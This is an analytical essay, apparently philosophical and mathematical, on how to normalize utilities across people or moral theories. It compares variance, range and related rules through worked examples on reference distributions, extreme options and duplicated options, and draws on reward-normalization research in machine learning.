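Suppose option X would end Dora's severe pain, while Ed and Fay would each slightly prefer option Y. Suppose also that there is a fact about how much is at stake, and that it is 100 units for Dora and 1 each for Ed and Fay, so the true totals are 100 for X and 2 for Y. If we normalize using this choice alone, the gap between X and Y becomes the same size for all three people, and Y wins by two to one. Normalizing across all the decisions they might face would help, since severe pain would then stand out among Dora's concerns. But if Dora cared more than other people about everything, normalization would still scale her utilities down to their level.

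For large groups, mistakes about intensity may matter less. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, shows that if a population is large enough and meets certain statistical conditions, one can often estimate the true sum of utilities accurately from very noisy comparisons between people. Even simple voting rules often select an optimal or nearly optimal option. Similar reasoning should apply to variance normalization if the people it scales down are spread evenly over the options, because overstatements and understatements would then roughly cancel. The errors will not cancel, and the objection is serious, if the people who care most want the same thing, as when a small group of patients needs an expensive treatment that nobody else wants to fund.

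Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three purposes a common scale might serve, and the force of the objection depends on which one is intended. If the scale is supposed to describe how strongly people feel, the objection looks decisive, though the three authors disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on real comparisons. If the purpose is fairness, scaling Dora down is the intended effect, just as it is with a utility monster. Democracies do something similar when they count a passionate vote and a casual one equally, an analogy Lockhart used to defend range normalization. A defender of the fairness reading accepts that the group will sometimes choose an option with a lower true total, and has to explain why Dora's pain should not be a reason to give her more than an equal say.

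If the common scale is only a convention for cases where no true comparison exists, then Dora does not really care more and the objection cannot arise. But it is hard to accept that no true comparison exists between people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues themselves begin by observing that we very often seem able to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

Fairness is a difficult basis for giving moral theories an equal say because a theory, unlike a person, cannot have a complaint about being treated unfairly. Sepielli objected to Lockhart's rule on this ground. If utilitarianism implies that a decision has low stakes, we should presumably represent it that way instead of inflating the stakes to match those of its rivals. MacAskill and colleagues concede this for theories that are comparable, and apply equal say only where there is no fact about how two theories compare. In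 that case, they argue, it makes no sense to say that one theory has higher stakes in general, so the decision-maker needs a scale that favours neither. Avoiding fanaticism is another reason for equal say, and it does not depend on fairness. A decision-maker may want to prevent a theory that she thinks almost certainly false from determining what she does.

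## How far can the reference distribution shift people's weights?

Variance normalization gives people an equal say only relative to a reference distribution, and a modest change of distribution can change the group's decision. Ana's utility is 10 for A, −90 for D and 0 for the other two options. Ben's is 10 for B, −90 for C and 0 for the other two. When all four options have a probability of 25%, A and B tie on total normalized utility. Now suppose A and B have 45% each, C has 8% and D has 2%. Ana's mean is 0.45 × 10 − 0.02 × 90 = 2.7, and her variance is 0.45 × 100 + 0.02 × 8,100 − 2.7² = 199.7, so her standard deviation is 14.1. Ben's variance is larger, at 685.7, because the option he dislikes has a probability of 8% rather than 2%. His standard deviation is 26.2. A's total is therefore 10/14.1 = 0.71 and B's is 10/26.2 = 0.38, so A wins.

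If we swap the probabilities of C and D, the two standard deviations also swap, and B wins by the same margin. Neither person's preferences have changed, A and B are as probable as before, and nobody wants C or D.

| Probabilities of A, B, C, D (%) | Ana's standard deviation | Ben's standard deviation | Ana's relative weight | Winner, variance | Winner, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 40.6 | 40.6 | 1.00 | tie | tie |
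| 45, 45, 8, 2 | 14.1 | 26.2 | 1.85 | A | tie |
| 45, 45, 2, 8 | 26.2 | 14.1 | 0.54 | B | tie |
| 49.5, 49.5, 0.8, 0.2 | 6.6 | 9.8 | 1.50 | A | tie |

Range normalization gives a tie in every row because it does not use the probabilities. With variance normalization, C and D still matter a good deal when their combined probability is only 1%. If A and B each have probability a, Ana's variance minus Ben's is 18,000 × a × (p(D) − p(C)), so A wins whenever C is more probable than D, however small the difference. Raising the probability of C helps Ana because Ben's dislike of C then accounts for more of his variance, which leaves less weight for his preference between A and B.

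These figures, and the derivations below, are original calculations except where a source is named.

### Moving probability onto one option

Suppose we take a small fraction ε of every option's probability and put it all on option x. Let d be the gap between a person's utility for x and her old mean. Her average squared distance from the old mean becomes (1 − ε)σ² + εd². Her mean also moves, by εd, so we subtract (εd)² to get the new variance:

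(1 − ε)σ² + εd² − ε²d² = (1 − ε)(σ² + εd²).

When ε is small, the variance changes by about ε(d² − σ²), where d² − σ² is the influence function of the variance. So extra probability on x lowers a person's weight if x lies more than one standard deviation from her mean, and raises it if x lies closer. For larger ε the threshold rises to σ/√(1 − ε), which is 1.05 standard deviations when ε is 10%.

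The possible losses are much larger than the possible gains. A person gains most when x lies at her mean, and moving 1% of the probability then raises her weight by only about 0.5%. With equal probabilities, D lies 1.7 standard deviations below Ana's mean, and moving 1% onto it raises her standard deviation by 1%. With probabilities of 45%, 45%, 8% and 2%, D lies 6.6 standard deviations below her mean, and moving 1% onto it raises her standard deviation by 19%, from 14.1 to 16.8. Rare options can shift weights most because they can lie farthest from the mean. If an option with probability p lies a distance d from the mean, the variance is at least pd², so d can't exceed 1/√p standard deviations. That limit is 2 standard deviations for an option with a probability of 25%, and 7 for one with 2%.

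Such changes barely affect the weight of Cleo, who values two options at 50 and two at −50. With equal probabilities, every option lies exactly one standard deviation from her mean, so moving 10% of the probability onto any of them lowers her standard deviation by only 0.5%. Moving 10% onto D raises Ana's standard deviation by 8%.

The choice between A and B depends on how Ana's weight compares with Ben's, so an option that is equally extreme for both of them makes little difference. If z is the distance of x from a person's mean in her own standard deviations, Ana's relative weight changes by a proportion of about

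ε (z²(Ben) − z²(Ana)) / 2.

With equal probabilities, D lies 1.7 standard deviations from Ana's mean but only 0.5 from Ben's. Moving 5% of the probability onto D lowers Ana's relative weight from 1 to 0.94, which is enough to make B win.

### The span of attainable weights

To find the largest possible effect, we can write the variance as an average over pairs of options, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do in their voting-power theorem. Ana's relative weight is Ben's standard deviation divided by hers, so its square is

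Σ p(x) p(y) (Ben's gap)² / Σ p(x) p(y) (Ana's gap)²,

where both sums run over all pairs. Each term in the top sum equals the matching term in the bottom sum multiplied by the square of Ben's gap divided by Ana's. The whole fraction is therefore a weighted average of those squared ratios, and an average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it. So Ana's relative weight always lies between the smallest and the largest ratio of Ben's gap to hers, over all pairs of options.

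A distribution that puts all its probability on one pair gives that pair's ratio, so both ends of the span are attainable. If every option must have positive probability, we can still get as close to the ends as we like. Every value in between is attainable because the relative weight changes continuously with the probabilities.

| Pair | Ana's gap | Ben's gap | Ana's relative weight as the probability concentrates on this pair |
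|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| A and C | 10 | 90 | 9 |
| A and D | 100 | 0 | approaches 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 100 | grows without limit |
| B and D | 90 | 10 | 0.11 |
| C and D | 90 | 90 | 1 |

For Ana and Ben, the span includes every positive relative weight, because each of them is indifferent between two options that the other sees as 100 apart. If A and B were the only options, the span would be the single number 1, so the other weights are possible only because of C and D.

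The argument needs only non-negative weights on the pairs, so it still holds if one option's availability depends on another's, although the voting-power theorem assumes that it does not.

Range normalization always gives a relative weight inside the span. Let R be the largest ratio of Ben's gap to Ana's over all pairs of options. Ben's range is his gap between the options he likes best and least, which is at most R times Ana's gap between those options, and so at most R times her range. Exchanging Ana and Ben gives the lower limit. So for any two people, variance normalization with a suitable distribution gives the same result as range normalization. Max-mean normalization can fall outside the span. A Top-Heavy person and her Bottom-Heavy mirror image have the same gap on every pair, so variance normalization always gives them equal weight, but max-mean gave one of them nine times the weight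 of the other.

### Power over the distribution

Whoever sets the reference distribution can settle the choice between A and B just by persuading people that one unwanted option is more probable than another, without changing anyone's preferences or taking a position on A or B. Suppose a group contains sixty people like Ana and forty like Ben. If the four options are equally probable, A wins. If D has 8%, C has 2% and the rest is split evenly between A and B, B wins by 28.3 to 22.9. For A to win under that distribution, people like Ana would have to make up about 65% of the group. If we swap the probabilities of C and D, they need to make up only about 35%.

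It may be hard to show that she has chosen badly. MacAskill and colleagues explain that the probabilities can represent the "size" of each option, meaning its share of the space of possibilities, rather than anyone's beliefs about how likely it is. If the 8% for D were a forecast, a record of past decisions might show that it was too high. It is much less clear what evidence could show that 8% overstates D's share of the space of possibilities.

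She could also influence the result by drawing up the list of options. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* warns that methods that enumerate possible actions or policies may be exploitable by "adversarial enumeration". For example, if every option gets the same probability, an ally of Ana's could list several variants of C, which has the same effect as moving probability onto C.

Range normalization can be manipulated in this way too. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Kenneth Arrow noted in 1951 that the rule's results are sensitive to adding or deleting dominated alternatives, meaning those that everybody likes less than some other alternative. Both C and D are dominated, C by A and D by B. If we delete C, Ana's range is still 100 but Ben's shrinks from 100 to 10, and B beats A by 1.9 to 1. If we delete D instead, A wins by the same margin. The tie in the table therefore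 depends on including both C and D.

Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, makes a similar complaint about the Borda rule, which scores an option by counting how many others each voter ranks below it. Nehring calls the rule "highly and implausibly sensitive" to the inclusion of inferior options and minor variants. In Ana and Ben's case, for example, A and B tie under the Borda rule when all four options are listed, but B wins when C is missing.

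Nehring and *Quantifying Inefficiency* both propose remedies that reduce the influence of inferior options. Nehring makes the weights of the comparison options depend on the voters' preferences. *Quantifying Inefficiency* normalizes only over the Pareto frontier, the options where we can't make anybody better off without making somebody else worse off. A similar remedy for variance normalization would give C and D a probability of 0 and restore the tie between A and B. But the reference distribution would then depend on everybody's preferences, and Ana's unit could change because Ben's preferences had changed.

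Weights can also shift without anyone trying to shift them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues considered using the decision-maker's current beliefs as the reference distribution, but rejected the idea partly because the scale would then change whenever she learned something or made another decision. She might choose one option knowing that choosing it would make her wish she had chosen another. In Ana and Ben's case, news that made D slightly more probable than C would switch the choice from A to B, even though the news was not about A or B.

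### When the choice hardly matters

If people roughly agree about the probabilities, the weights can't differ much. Suppose that two candidate distributions, p and q, never differ by more than a factor of k on any option. Because the mean minimizes the average squared distance, a person's variance under q is at most her average squared distance, under q, from her mean under p. Since no probability under q is more than k times its value under p,

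σ²(q) ≤ Σ q(x) (u(x) − μ(p))² ≤ k Σ p(x) (u(x) − μ(p))² = k σ²(p).

The same holds with p and q exchanged, so switching between them changes each person's standard deviation by at most a factor of √k. At worst, one person's standard deviation rises by that factor and another's falls by it, so the ratio of their weights changes by at most a factor of k.

This result resembles a better-known one in probability theory, the Holley–Stroock perturbation result, and *Exponential inequalities in probability spaces revisited* (2023) gives a proof of the latter. It shows that if certain inequalities hold under one probability distribution, they also hold, with an adjusted constant, under any other distribution whose probabilities differ from the first's by bounded factors.

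Swapping the 8% and the 2% changes two probabilities by a factor of 4. Ana's relative weight falls from 1.85 to 0.54, a factor of 3.4, which is fairly close to the limit because C and D are rare but account for most of Ben's and Ana's variance, respectively. The change approaches the full factor of k only when each person's variance comes almost entirely from a different rare option, and the probability of one option is multiplied by k while that of the other is divided by k.

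The limit is less reassuring for very rare options, because people can easily disagree about their probabilities by a factor of 10 or 100. It gives no protection if an option has a probability of 0 in one distribution and more than 0 in the other. Some of the proposed distributions are also very far apart. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests that a policy's probability might depend on its complexity, or that all policies might be equally probable. If each extra bit in a policy's description halves its probability, a policy whose description is ten bits longer than another's is 1,024 times less probable.

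The same limit gives a test for groups of any size. The test compares two options by adding up the normalized utility gaps of everyone who prefers the first and dividing by the total for everyone who prefers the second. Changing the distribution changes each gap by at most a factor of √k, so this ratio changes by at most a factor of k. If the ratio is greater than k, the first option wins under both distributions. In a group of ninety people like Ana and ten like Ben, equal probabilities give A a lead over B of 9 to 1, so B can't overtake A unless some option's probability changes by a factor of at least 9. The test also helps when members of a group disagree about the probabilities. If their estimates for each option are all within a factor of 2 of one another, an option that leads by more than 2 to 1 on one member's estimates leads on everyone's.

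In a few cases, the reference distribution has no effect on two people's relative weight. With only two options, there is only one pair of options to compare, so the relative weight is fixed. It is also fixed, for any number of options, if the two people have identical or exactly opposite preferences. In all other cases, the ratio of the two people's utility differences is not the same for every pair of options, so some change of distribution will shift their relative weight.

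But a shift in weights need not change the decision. Suppose Gus rates three options X, Y and Z at 10, 8 and 0, and Hana rates them at 0, 7 and 10. The ratio of Gus's rating gap to Hana's is 2/7 for X and Y, 1 for X and Z, and 8/3 for Y and Z, so Hana's relative weight can be anything from 2/7 to 8/3. Y beats X whenever her weight is above 2/7 and beats Z whenever it is below 8/3, so Y wins under every distribution that gives all three options some probability. The same holds for any two people who rank three options in opposite orders, provided both prefer the middle option to the same gamble between the other two. Gus and Hana, for example, both prefer Y to a coin flip between X and Z.

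That guarantee fails if the list includes an option that nobody would choose. Suppose W is worth −100 to Gus and 0 to Hana, and all four options have equal probability. Gus's standard deviation rises to 46.1, while Hana's is 4.4, so her relative weight is 10.5 and Z wins.

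## Does variance normalization resist a single extreme option better than range normalization?

An option that nobody would choose can still reduce someone's influence, as W did for Gus. Range normalization seems especially vulnerable to this, because a single extreme option can set a person's whole scale however improbable it is. Variance normalization gives a rare option less effect, so it resists extremes better if they are rare enough. How rare they must be depends on how extreme they are, and in the best-known example their probability must be below one in a quadrillion.

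### The absolutist and the murderer

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a bounded utilitarianism, on which the best possible outcome is worth ten billion happy lives and the worst is as bad as ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Under range normalization, a lie is as wrong on the absolutist view as forcing ten billion people into agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, and this would hold even if her credence in the ban were only 0.000001%.

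The example works only if a single scale applies to every decision Sophie might face. If she rescaled both theories within this decision alone, the gap between lying and telling the truth would be the same size on each, and she should do what utilitarianism recommends because she has 99% credence in it.

Suppose that the family has four members and that a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good. Saving the family is then worth 4 units on a utilitarian scale 20 billion units long, or one five-billionth of its range, while on the absolutist theory lying loses the whole range. Range normalization therefore favors obeying the ban whenever Sophie's credence in it exceeds about one in five billion. This figure and those below are original calculations unless a source is named.

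### Rare options and large ones

Suppose an option has probability e and lies a distance M from the mean of the other options, whose variance is s². By the formula for moving probability onto one option, the total variance is

(1 − e)(s² + eM²).

For fixed M, the extreme option's contribution to the variance, eM², goes to zero as e does, while its effect on the range is the same for every positive e.

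Dropping D from Ana and Ben's list shows the difference. Ana's utilities for A, B and C are then 10, 0 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 10 and −90. Suppose C has probability e, and A and B share the rest equally. Then s² is 25 for both people, but M is 5 for Ana and 95 for Ben. The table gives Ana's weight relative to Ben's.

| Probability of C | Range | Variance | Mean absolute difference | MADAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
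| 0.001 | 10 | 1.17 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.81 | 4.27 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11.0 | 13.0 | 19.0 |

In a mixed group, these figures are the majority that people like Ben need to get B instead of A. Without C, a bare majority would do. With C on the list, range normalization requires people like Ben to outnumber people like Ana by more than ten to one, even if C has a probability of one in a billion. When C has a probability of 1%, variance normalization requires 2.14 to one, and MADAM, which uses the average distance from the median, requires 1.18 to one. But variance normalization does worse than range normalization once C's probability passes 38%, and the other two rules do worse once it passes a third.

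If C keeps a probability of 1% but its utility for Ben falls from −90 to −900, Ana's relative weight under variance normalization rises from 2.14 to 18. At −9,000 it is 179. Under range normalization it goes from 10 to 91 to 901, so under both rules her weight ends up growing in proportion to the size of the extreme. Variance normalization therefore reduces an extreme option's influence when the option is improbable, but doesn't limit that influence as the option gets worse. Because variance depends on the square of the size, an extreme ten times as large has to be a hundred times as rare to have the same effect, whereas under MADAM it only has to be ten times as rare.

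The extreme option roughly doubles the variance when e = (s/M)². For Ben's original dislike of C, this threshold is 1 in 361.

Sophie's utilitarianism has far larger extremes. Suppose that its best and worst outcomes have a combined probability of e, split equally, and that all other options differ by only a few lives. Its standard deviation is then about √e × 10 billion. Suppose also that half the options, by probability, break the absolutist's rules. The credence in absolutism at which the ban takes over is then 1/√e times as high under variance normalization as under range normalization. If e is one in a million, the ban prevails at any credence above about one in five million, instead of one in five billion. This threshold is a thousand times higher, but Sophie still may not lie at 1% credence. She may lie at that credence only if e is below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, or below about 2 × 10⁻⁸ under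 MADAM.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues correctly describe the extreme outcomes of such a theory as unlikely, but being unlikely is not enough to limit their effect on the variance. A distribution over everything anyone could conceivably choose might make decisions about ten billion lives improbable enough, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

### People who object to very little

The same arithmetic can also give a person far more influence than range normalization would. Suppose Ivy objects equally to a set of options with total probability q and is indifferent among the rest. If her original utilities for the two groups differ by 1, their variance is q(1 − q). Dividing by the standard deviation increases the difference to 1/√(q(1 − q)), which is 2 when q is 50% and about 10 when q is 1%.

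The table shows how many people it takes to balance Ivy when one of those options comes up, if they want that option and their own preferences divide the options in half.

| Share of options Ivy objects to | Range | Variance | Mean absolute difference | MADAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 1% | 1 | 5.0 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 16 | 250 | 500 |

The rules that best protected Ben's say over A and B also give Ivy the most power over the things she dislikes. Both results occur because a rare option that hardly affects a person's measured spread stays very far out on her normalized scale.

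Someone who accepts the equal-say argument may not mind, since Ivy has no influence over the other 99% of options and it seems reasonable for her to have more over the remaining 1%. But her preferences would look the same whether she objected to losing her home or to a color of paint. The effect also makes Sophie's position worse, because if lies and other forbidden acts make up 1% of the options instead of half, the probability of the utilitarian extremes has to be about 25 times lower still before she may lie.

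This effect is well known in machine learning, where researchers often standardize the scores, or rewards, that a language model's answers earn in training. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that if one answer out of N gets a different score and all the others tie, its standardized score can reach √(N − 1), however small the original difference. That is 2.65 for 8 answers and 15.97 for 256. *Part I* (2025) notes that when a model's answers to a question are almost all right or almost all wrong, dividing by the tiny standard deviation can make training overemphasize extremely hard questions.

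One remedy is to set a floor under the divisor. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) does this when training planning agents for mobile devices, to avoid magnifying small differences in efficiency between successful attempts. Its floor is a fixed number, which makes sense because the rewards already share a scale. People's utilities don't, so their floor would have to be relative, such as a tenth of each person's range. No gap could then exceed 10 after normalization, and Ivy's power would stop growing once she objected to less than about 1% of the options. This rule is a hybrid that becomes range normalization for people with rare objections.

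### The doomsday trolley

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) describes an experiment in which an extreme option changed what a trained agent did. The experiment used a version of the trolley problem on a small grid. A trolley moves one square to the right at each step, towards a group of X people. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and if it is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns and hits one bystander instead. In the doomsday version, the agent can also trigger an event that harms many people.

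Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent credence in two moral theories, a utilitarian one that counts everyone harmed and a deontological one that counts only harm the agent causes.

| Theory | Switch (crash into 1) | Do nothing (crash into X) | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

The agent learned by trial and error, with each theory's values divided by a standard deviation averaged over the situations it met. X varied from 1 to 10 during training. After 10 million steps, Ecoffet and Lehman charted the agent's choice for 300 values of X and 300 divisions of credence between the theories. Each chart comes from a single training run, so the exact boundaries mean little, but the overall change is clear. With the doomsday option available, the agent did nothing in many cases where it otherwise pulled the switch, although it never chose doomsday.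 The doomsday option raised utilitarianism's variance by more than deontology's, which weakened the utilitarian vote for switching.

A one-shot calculation with X = 10, normalizing over the listed options with equal probabilities, shows how large the effect can be. With only two options, each theory's gap is 2 standard deviations, so switching wins if utilitarianism has a credence above 0.50. Adding doomsday raises the standard deviations to 138.9 for utilitarianism and 4.5 for deontology. The utilitarian gap of 9 is then 0.065 standard deviations and the deontological gap of 1 is 0.222, so switching wins only if utilitarianism has a credence above about 0.77.

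Range normalization requires almost the same credence in utilitarianism as variance normalization, 0.769 against 0.774. Variance normalization has no advantage here because doomsday, with a probability of one third, is not rare. Lowering that probability reduces the required credence slowly, because doomsday's utilitarian value is 65 standard deviations from the mean of the other two options. The required credence is still 0.76 when doomsday has a probability of 1%, and falls to 0.66 at 0.1% and 0.54 at 0.01%.

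Ecoffet and Lehman also tested Nash voting, in which each theory freely allocates a limited number of votes. The doomsday option did not affect it, since neither theory gained by voting for an option that would not win. But in another version of the trolley problem, Nash voting always picked one theory's favorite over an obvious compromise, while variance normalization easily found the compromise.

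### Deleting the options nobody wants

Both theories rate doomsday below the other two options, so the agent could delete it before computing the variances. Ecoffet and Lehman rejected this as a general solution because a third theory that favored doomsday would bring it back, even if the agent gave that theory very little credence. If the agent has 0.1% credence in a theory that favors doomsday and is indifferent between the other two options, doomsday is no longer dominated and has to stay on the list. The share of the remaining credence that utilitarianism needs then rises from 50% to 77%, although the new theory has no preference about whether the agent pulls the switch.

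With people, a single eccentric or prankster could do the same. Normalizing only over the Pareto frontier, as *Quantifying Inefficiency* does, has the same weakness. If one person in a thousand likes C best, C is back on the frontier, and Ben's range rises from 10 to 100.

Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that a full solution may be impossible without other undesirable effects, and cite Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. In their summary, any deterministic voting system must be a dictatorship if it respects unanimous preferences and never lets an added option change the choice between the others. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) responds to a similar conflict by weakening the second requirement, so that removing an option must preserve the ranking of the others only if that option counts as comparable with them. The result is a form of utilitarianism whose evaluation can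 vary with the set of available options.

Fixing the reference distribution once for all decisions avoids part of the problem, because adding doomsday to one menu then changes nobody's scale. But the weights still depend on the probability of doomsday in that distribution, and the trolley calculation came out almost as badly at 1% as at one third.

### Scales that ignore the extremes

Statisticians often use measures of spread that leave out the most extreme values, and several machine learning projects do the same with rewards. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) divides rewards by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values, because a robot that falls over gets a very large penalty. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) divides by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

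If we use that percentile gap for Ana and Ben, C has no effect while its probability is below 5%, and both have a gap of 10 and equal weight. When C's probability passes 5%, Ben's gap jumps to 100 and Ana's relative weight rises from 1 to 10, so a small disagreement about how probable C is could decide the result. The rule also ignores people whose only concerns are in the tails. Ivy, for example, objects to 1% of the options, so her percentile gap is zero and she gets no scale.

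Other methods change the utilities themselves. Chen and colleagues replace each reward with a normal-distribution score based on its rank, so the largest possible score is 1.53 for 8 answers and 2.89 for 256. Applied to people, this would lose information about the relative sizes of their utility gaps. Ben's gap between A and C is nine times his gap between A and B, and his choices among gambles reveal that ratio, but it can't be recovered from rank-based scores.

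*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) computes standard deviations from a fixed reference set and cuts off extreme scores, for example at 5 standard deviations. When C has a probability of 1%, it lies 8.8 standard deviations below Ben's mean, so the cutoff would weaken his vote against C. Cutoffs help with Ivy's excess power, but they would not restore any of Ben's influence over the choice between A and B, because his standard deviation stays the same.

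The recent tests of these alternatives use training rewards. *GDPO*, a January 2026 method for training language models on several rewards at once, divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, much as variance normalization does with people's utilities. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a rule that measures gaps in units of the interquartile range and compresses large ones logarithmically. The tests trained Meituan's language model LongCat-Flash on writing, instruction following, mathematics and code. With division by the standard deviation, one answer often accounted for much of the total signal for a prompt. The compressed rule reduced this concentration in all four kinds of task.

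The extremes do not always matter, though. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) switched from a rule that scores each answer against the others in its batch to ordinary range normalization, and got similar results for two pairs of objectives, one of them harmlessness and helpfulness. But range normalization required knowing the range in advance. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that not dividing by the standard deviation improved training when rewards were noisy and close together, because the division magnified the noise.

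These tests are good evidence about how the scales behave with outliers, but they measure how well a model trains. Nobody is treated unfairly if a reward for short answers gets too little weight, so we cannot tell from them which scale gives people an equal say.

### Trimming theories instead of options

Another approach leaves each person's or theory's scale alone and changes how the results are added up. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The right room contains one person who has collapsed, and the left room has four residents, with a 50% chance that they are at home. The robot's utilitarian theory rates left at −1 and right at −2. Its deontological theory, which treats saving the visible person as an absolute obligation, rates left at −10,000 and right at −1,000. With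 credences of 99% in the utilitarian theory and 1% in the deontological theory, the expected values are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right because of a theory in which it has only 1% credence.

Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives to the expected value. For each option, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest ratings, up to a fraction k of the total credence at each end. The median is the extreme case, which keeps only the middle rating. With k at 10%, the robot ignores the deontological theory and goes left. They prove that theories with a combined credence of k or less cannot systematically dominate the trimmed mean, though theories with more than k can. They also prove that no group of theories with less than half the credence can systematically dominate the median.

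These rules still need normalization. Szabo and colleagues assume that the theories already share a scale, including a common zero, which a sum does not require. Suppose three people rate options X and Y. The first gives them 0 and 1, the second 3 and 2, and the third 5 and 5. The median is 3 for X and 2 for Y, so X wins. If we subtract 10 from both of the second person's ratings, which leaves her preferences unchanged, the medians become 0 and 1, and Y wins. The subtraction would not change which option has the larger sum.

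The trimmed mean also needs a repair because, as defined, it does not rescale the credences left after trimming, and different options can lose different amounts of credence. Suppose three theories have credences of 10%, 80% and 10%, and rate one option at −12, −10 and −8 and another at −8.5, −9 and −7. All three rank the second option higher. With k at 10%, trimming removes both small theories for the first option, which scores 0.8 × −10 = −8. It removes only the third theory for the second option, which scores 0.8 × −9 + 0.1 × −8.5 = −8.05, so the rule picks the option that every theory ranks lower. Cutting exactly 10% of the credence from each end, splitting a theory's credence where necessary, and then rescaling would prevent this.

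The bigger problem is that these rules ignore high stakes whether or not they are genuine. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that if one theory has more than half the credence, the median disregards all the others, however high the stakes are according to them. They lean towards moderate trimming as a compromise. In a group of a hundred people, trimming 10% at each end would discard Dora's rating of the option that leaves her in severe pain, because it would be the lowest anyone gave.

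## Can every option simply be given the same probability?

A group could try to avoid arguments about the reference distribution by giving each of n options the same probability, 1/n. This requires no forecasts, and nobody can complain that the distribution favors an option in advance. The geometric argument for equal say also assumes this uniform distribution. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong uses it as the default when the set of policies is finite and no other distribution is available.

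The main problem with equal probabilities is that they depend on how we count the options, and there is often more than one reasonable way to count them. The calculations below are original unless a source is named.

### Listing an option twice

Ana's utility is 10 for A, −90 for D and 0 for the other two options. Ben's is 10 for B, −90 for C and 0 for the other two. With equal probabilities, A and B tie. Suppose C is a plan for a new building, and somebody points out that the building could be green or grey. Neither Ana nor Ben cares about the color, but the list now has five options, each with a probability of 20%. Ana's mean is −16 and her variance is 1,384, so her standard deviation falls from 40.6 to 37.2. Ben's mean is −34 and his variance is 2,104, so his standard deviation rises to 45.9. A now beats B by 0.27 to 0.22. If we list D twice instead of C, the two standard deviations swap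 and B wins.

Listing C a second time raises its total probability from 25% to 40%, and more listings raise it further. If the list includes the building in six colors, forty people like Ana outvote sixty people like Ben.

Duplicating a popular option can also hurt the people who like it. If we list A twice, Ana's standard deviation is 38.3 and Ben's is 37.2, so B wins.

MacAskill and colleagues give a case with two moral theories. One rates options P, Q, R and S at 18, 16, 6 and 0, and the other rates them at 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both have a mean of 10 and a variance of 54. If S is split into two options with no morally relevant difference between them, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory's weight relative to the first falls by about 5%. That is enough to change what someone with 61% credence in the second theory should choose, from S to P.

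Armstrong compared five normalization rules on three properties, including whether duplicate options affect them. The table shows these findings and how listing C twice affects Ana's and Ben's weights, which are equal under every rule when each option appears once.

| Rule | Same unit for a utility function and its reverse | Unaffected by duplicate options | Unaffected by splitting a situation in two | Ana's relative weight when C appears twice |
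|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 |
| Max-mean | no | no | yes | 1.69 |
| Mean-min | no | no | yes | 0.76 |
| Variance | yes | no | no | 1.23 |
| Mean absolute difference | yes | no | no | 1.45 |

Duplicates don't affect range normalization, because a second copy of an option can't change a person's best or worst utility. Of the rules that do shift, variance normalization shifts least. MADAM, which Armstrong did not include, does worst on this example, with a relative weight of 1.90.

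### Sharing probability among duplicates

MacAskill and colleagues reply that when an option is split, its probability should be split too. If the green and grey buildings get 12.5% each and the other three options keep 25% each, everyone's variance stays the same, and A and B tie again. The split need not be even, because only the total for the two buildings matters.

This solves the problem once we know which options are duplicates, but the five options no longer have equal probabilities. Somebody has to decide that green and grey buildings are two versions of one option while A, B, C and D are four different options.

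We could merge any two options between which everyone is indifferent, so that the two buildings count once. But if Ben slightly prefers grey, rating it −89.9 instead of −90, the buildings no longer merge, the list has five options, and A wins. An arbitrarily small preference about paint would settle the choice between A and B. The same thing happens if Cleo joins the group and dislikes grey buildings. Ana's weight relative to Ben's then rises from 1 to 1.23, although neither has changed their preferences, so the rule no longer fixes each person's unit independently of everyone else's.

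Voting theorists use a looser test, under which options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them or level with them. This allows small differences between clones, but also large ones. For example, Gus rates X, Y and Z at 10, 8 and 0, and Hana rates them at 0, 7 and 10. X and Y pass because neither voter puts Z between them. Y and Z also pass, although Gus's ratings for them are 8 points apart. X and Z fail because Y is between them. Y would therefore have to merge with both X and Z, while X and Z stay separate.

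We can avoid sharp lines by scoring the similarity of each pair of options from 0 (entirely different) to 1 (identical) and giving each option a weight of 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to every option on the list, including itself. Two identical buildings then get a weight of one half each. If their similarity is 0.9 and the other options have nothing in common, each building gets 0.53, and Ana's relative weight is 1.02 instead of 1.23. A slight difference in color therefore changes the weights only slightly.

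But this method needs similarity scores, and people can disagree about those as easily as about probabilities. Color, for example, matters much more for a flag than for a warehouse. Basing the scores on preferences would bring back the dependence on who is in the group, and basing them on physical resemblance would count many features that nobody cares about.

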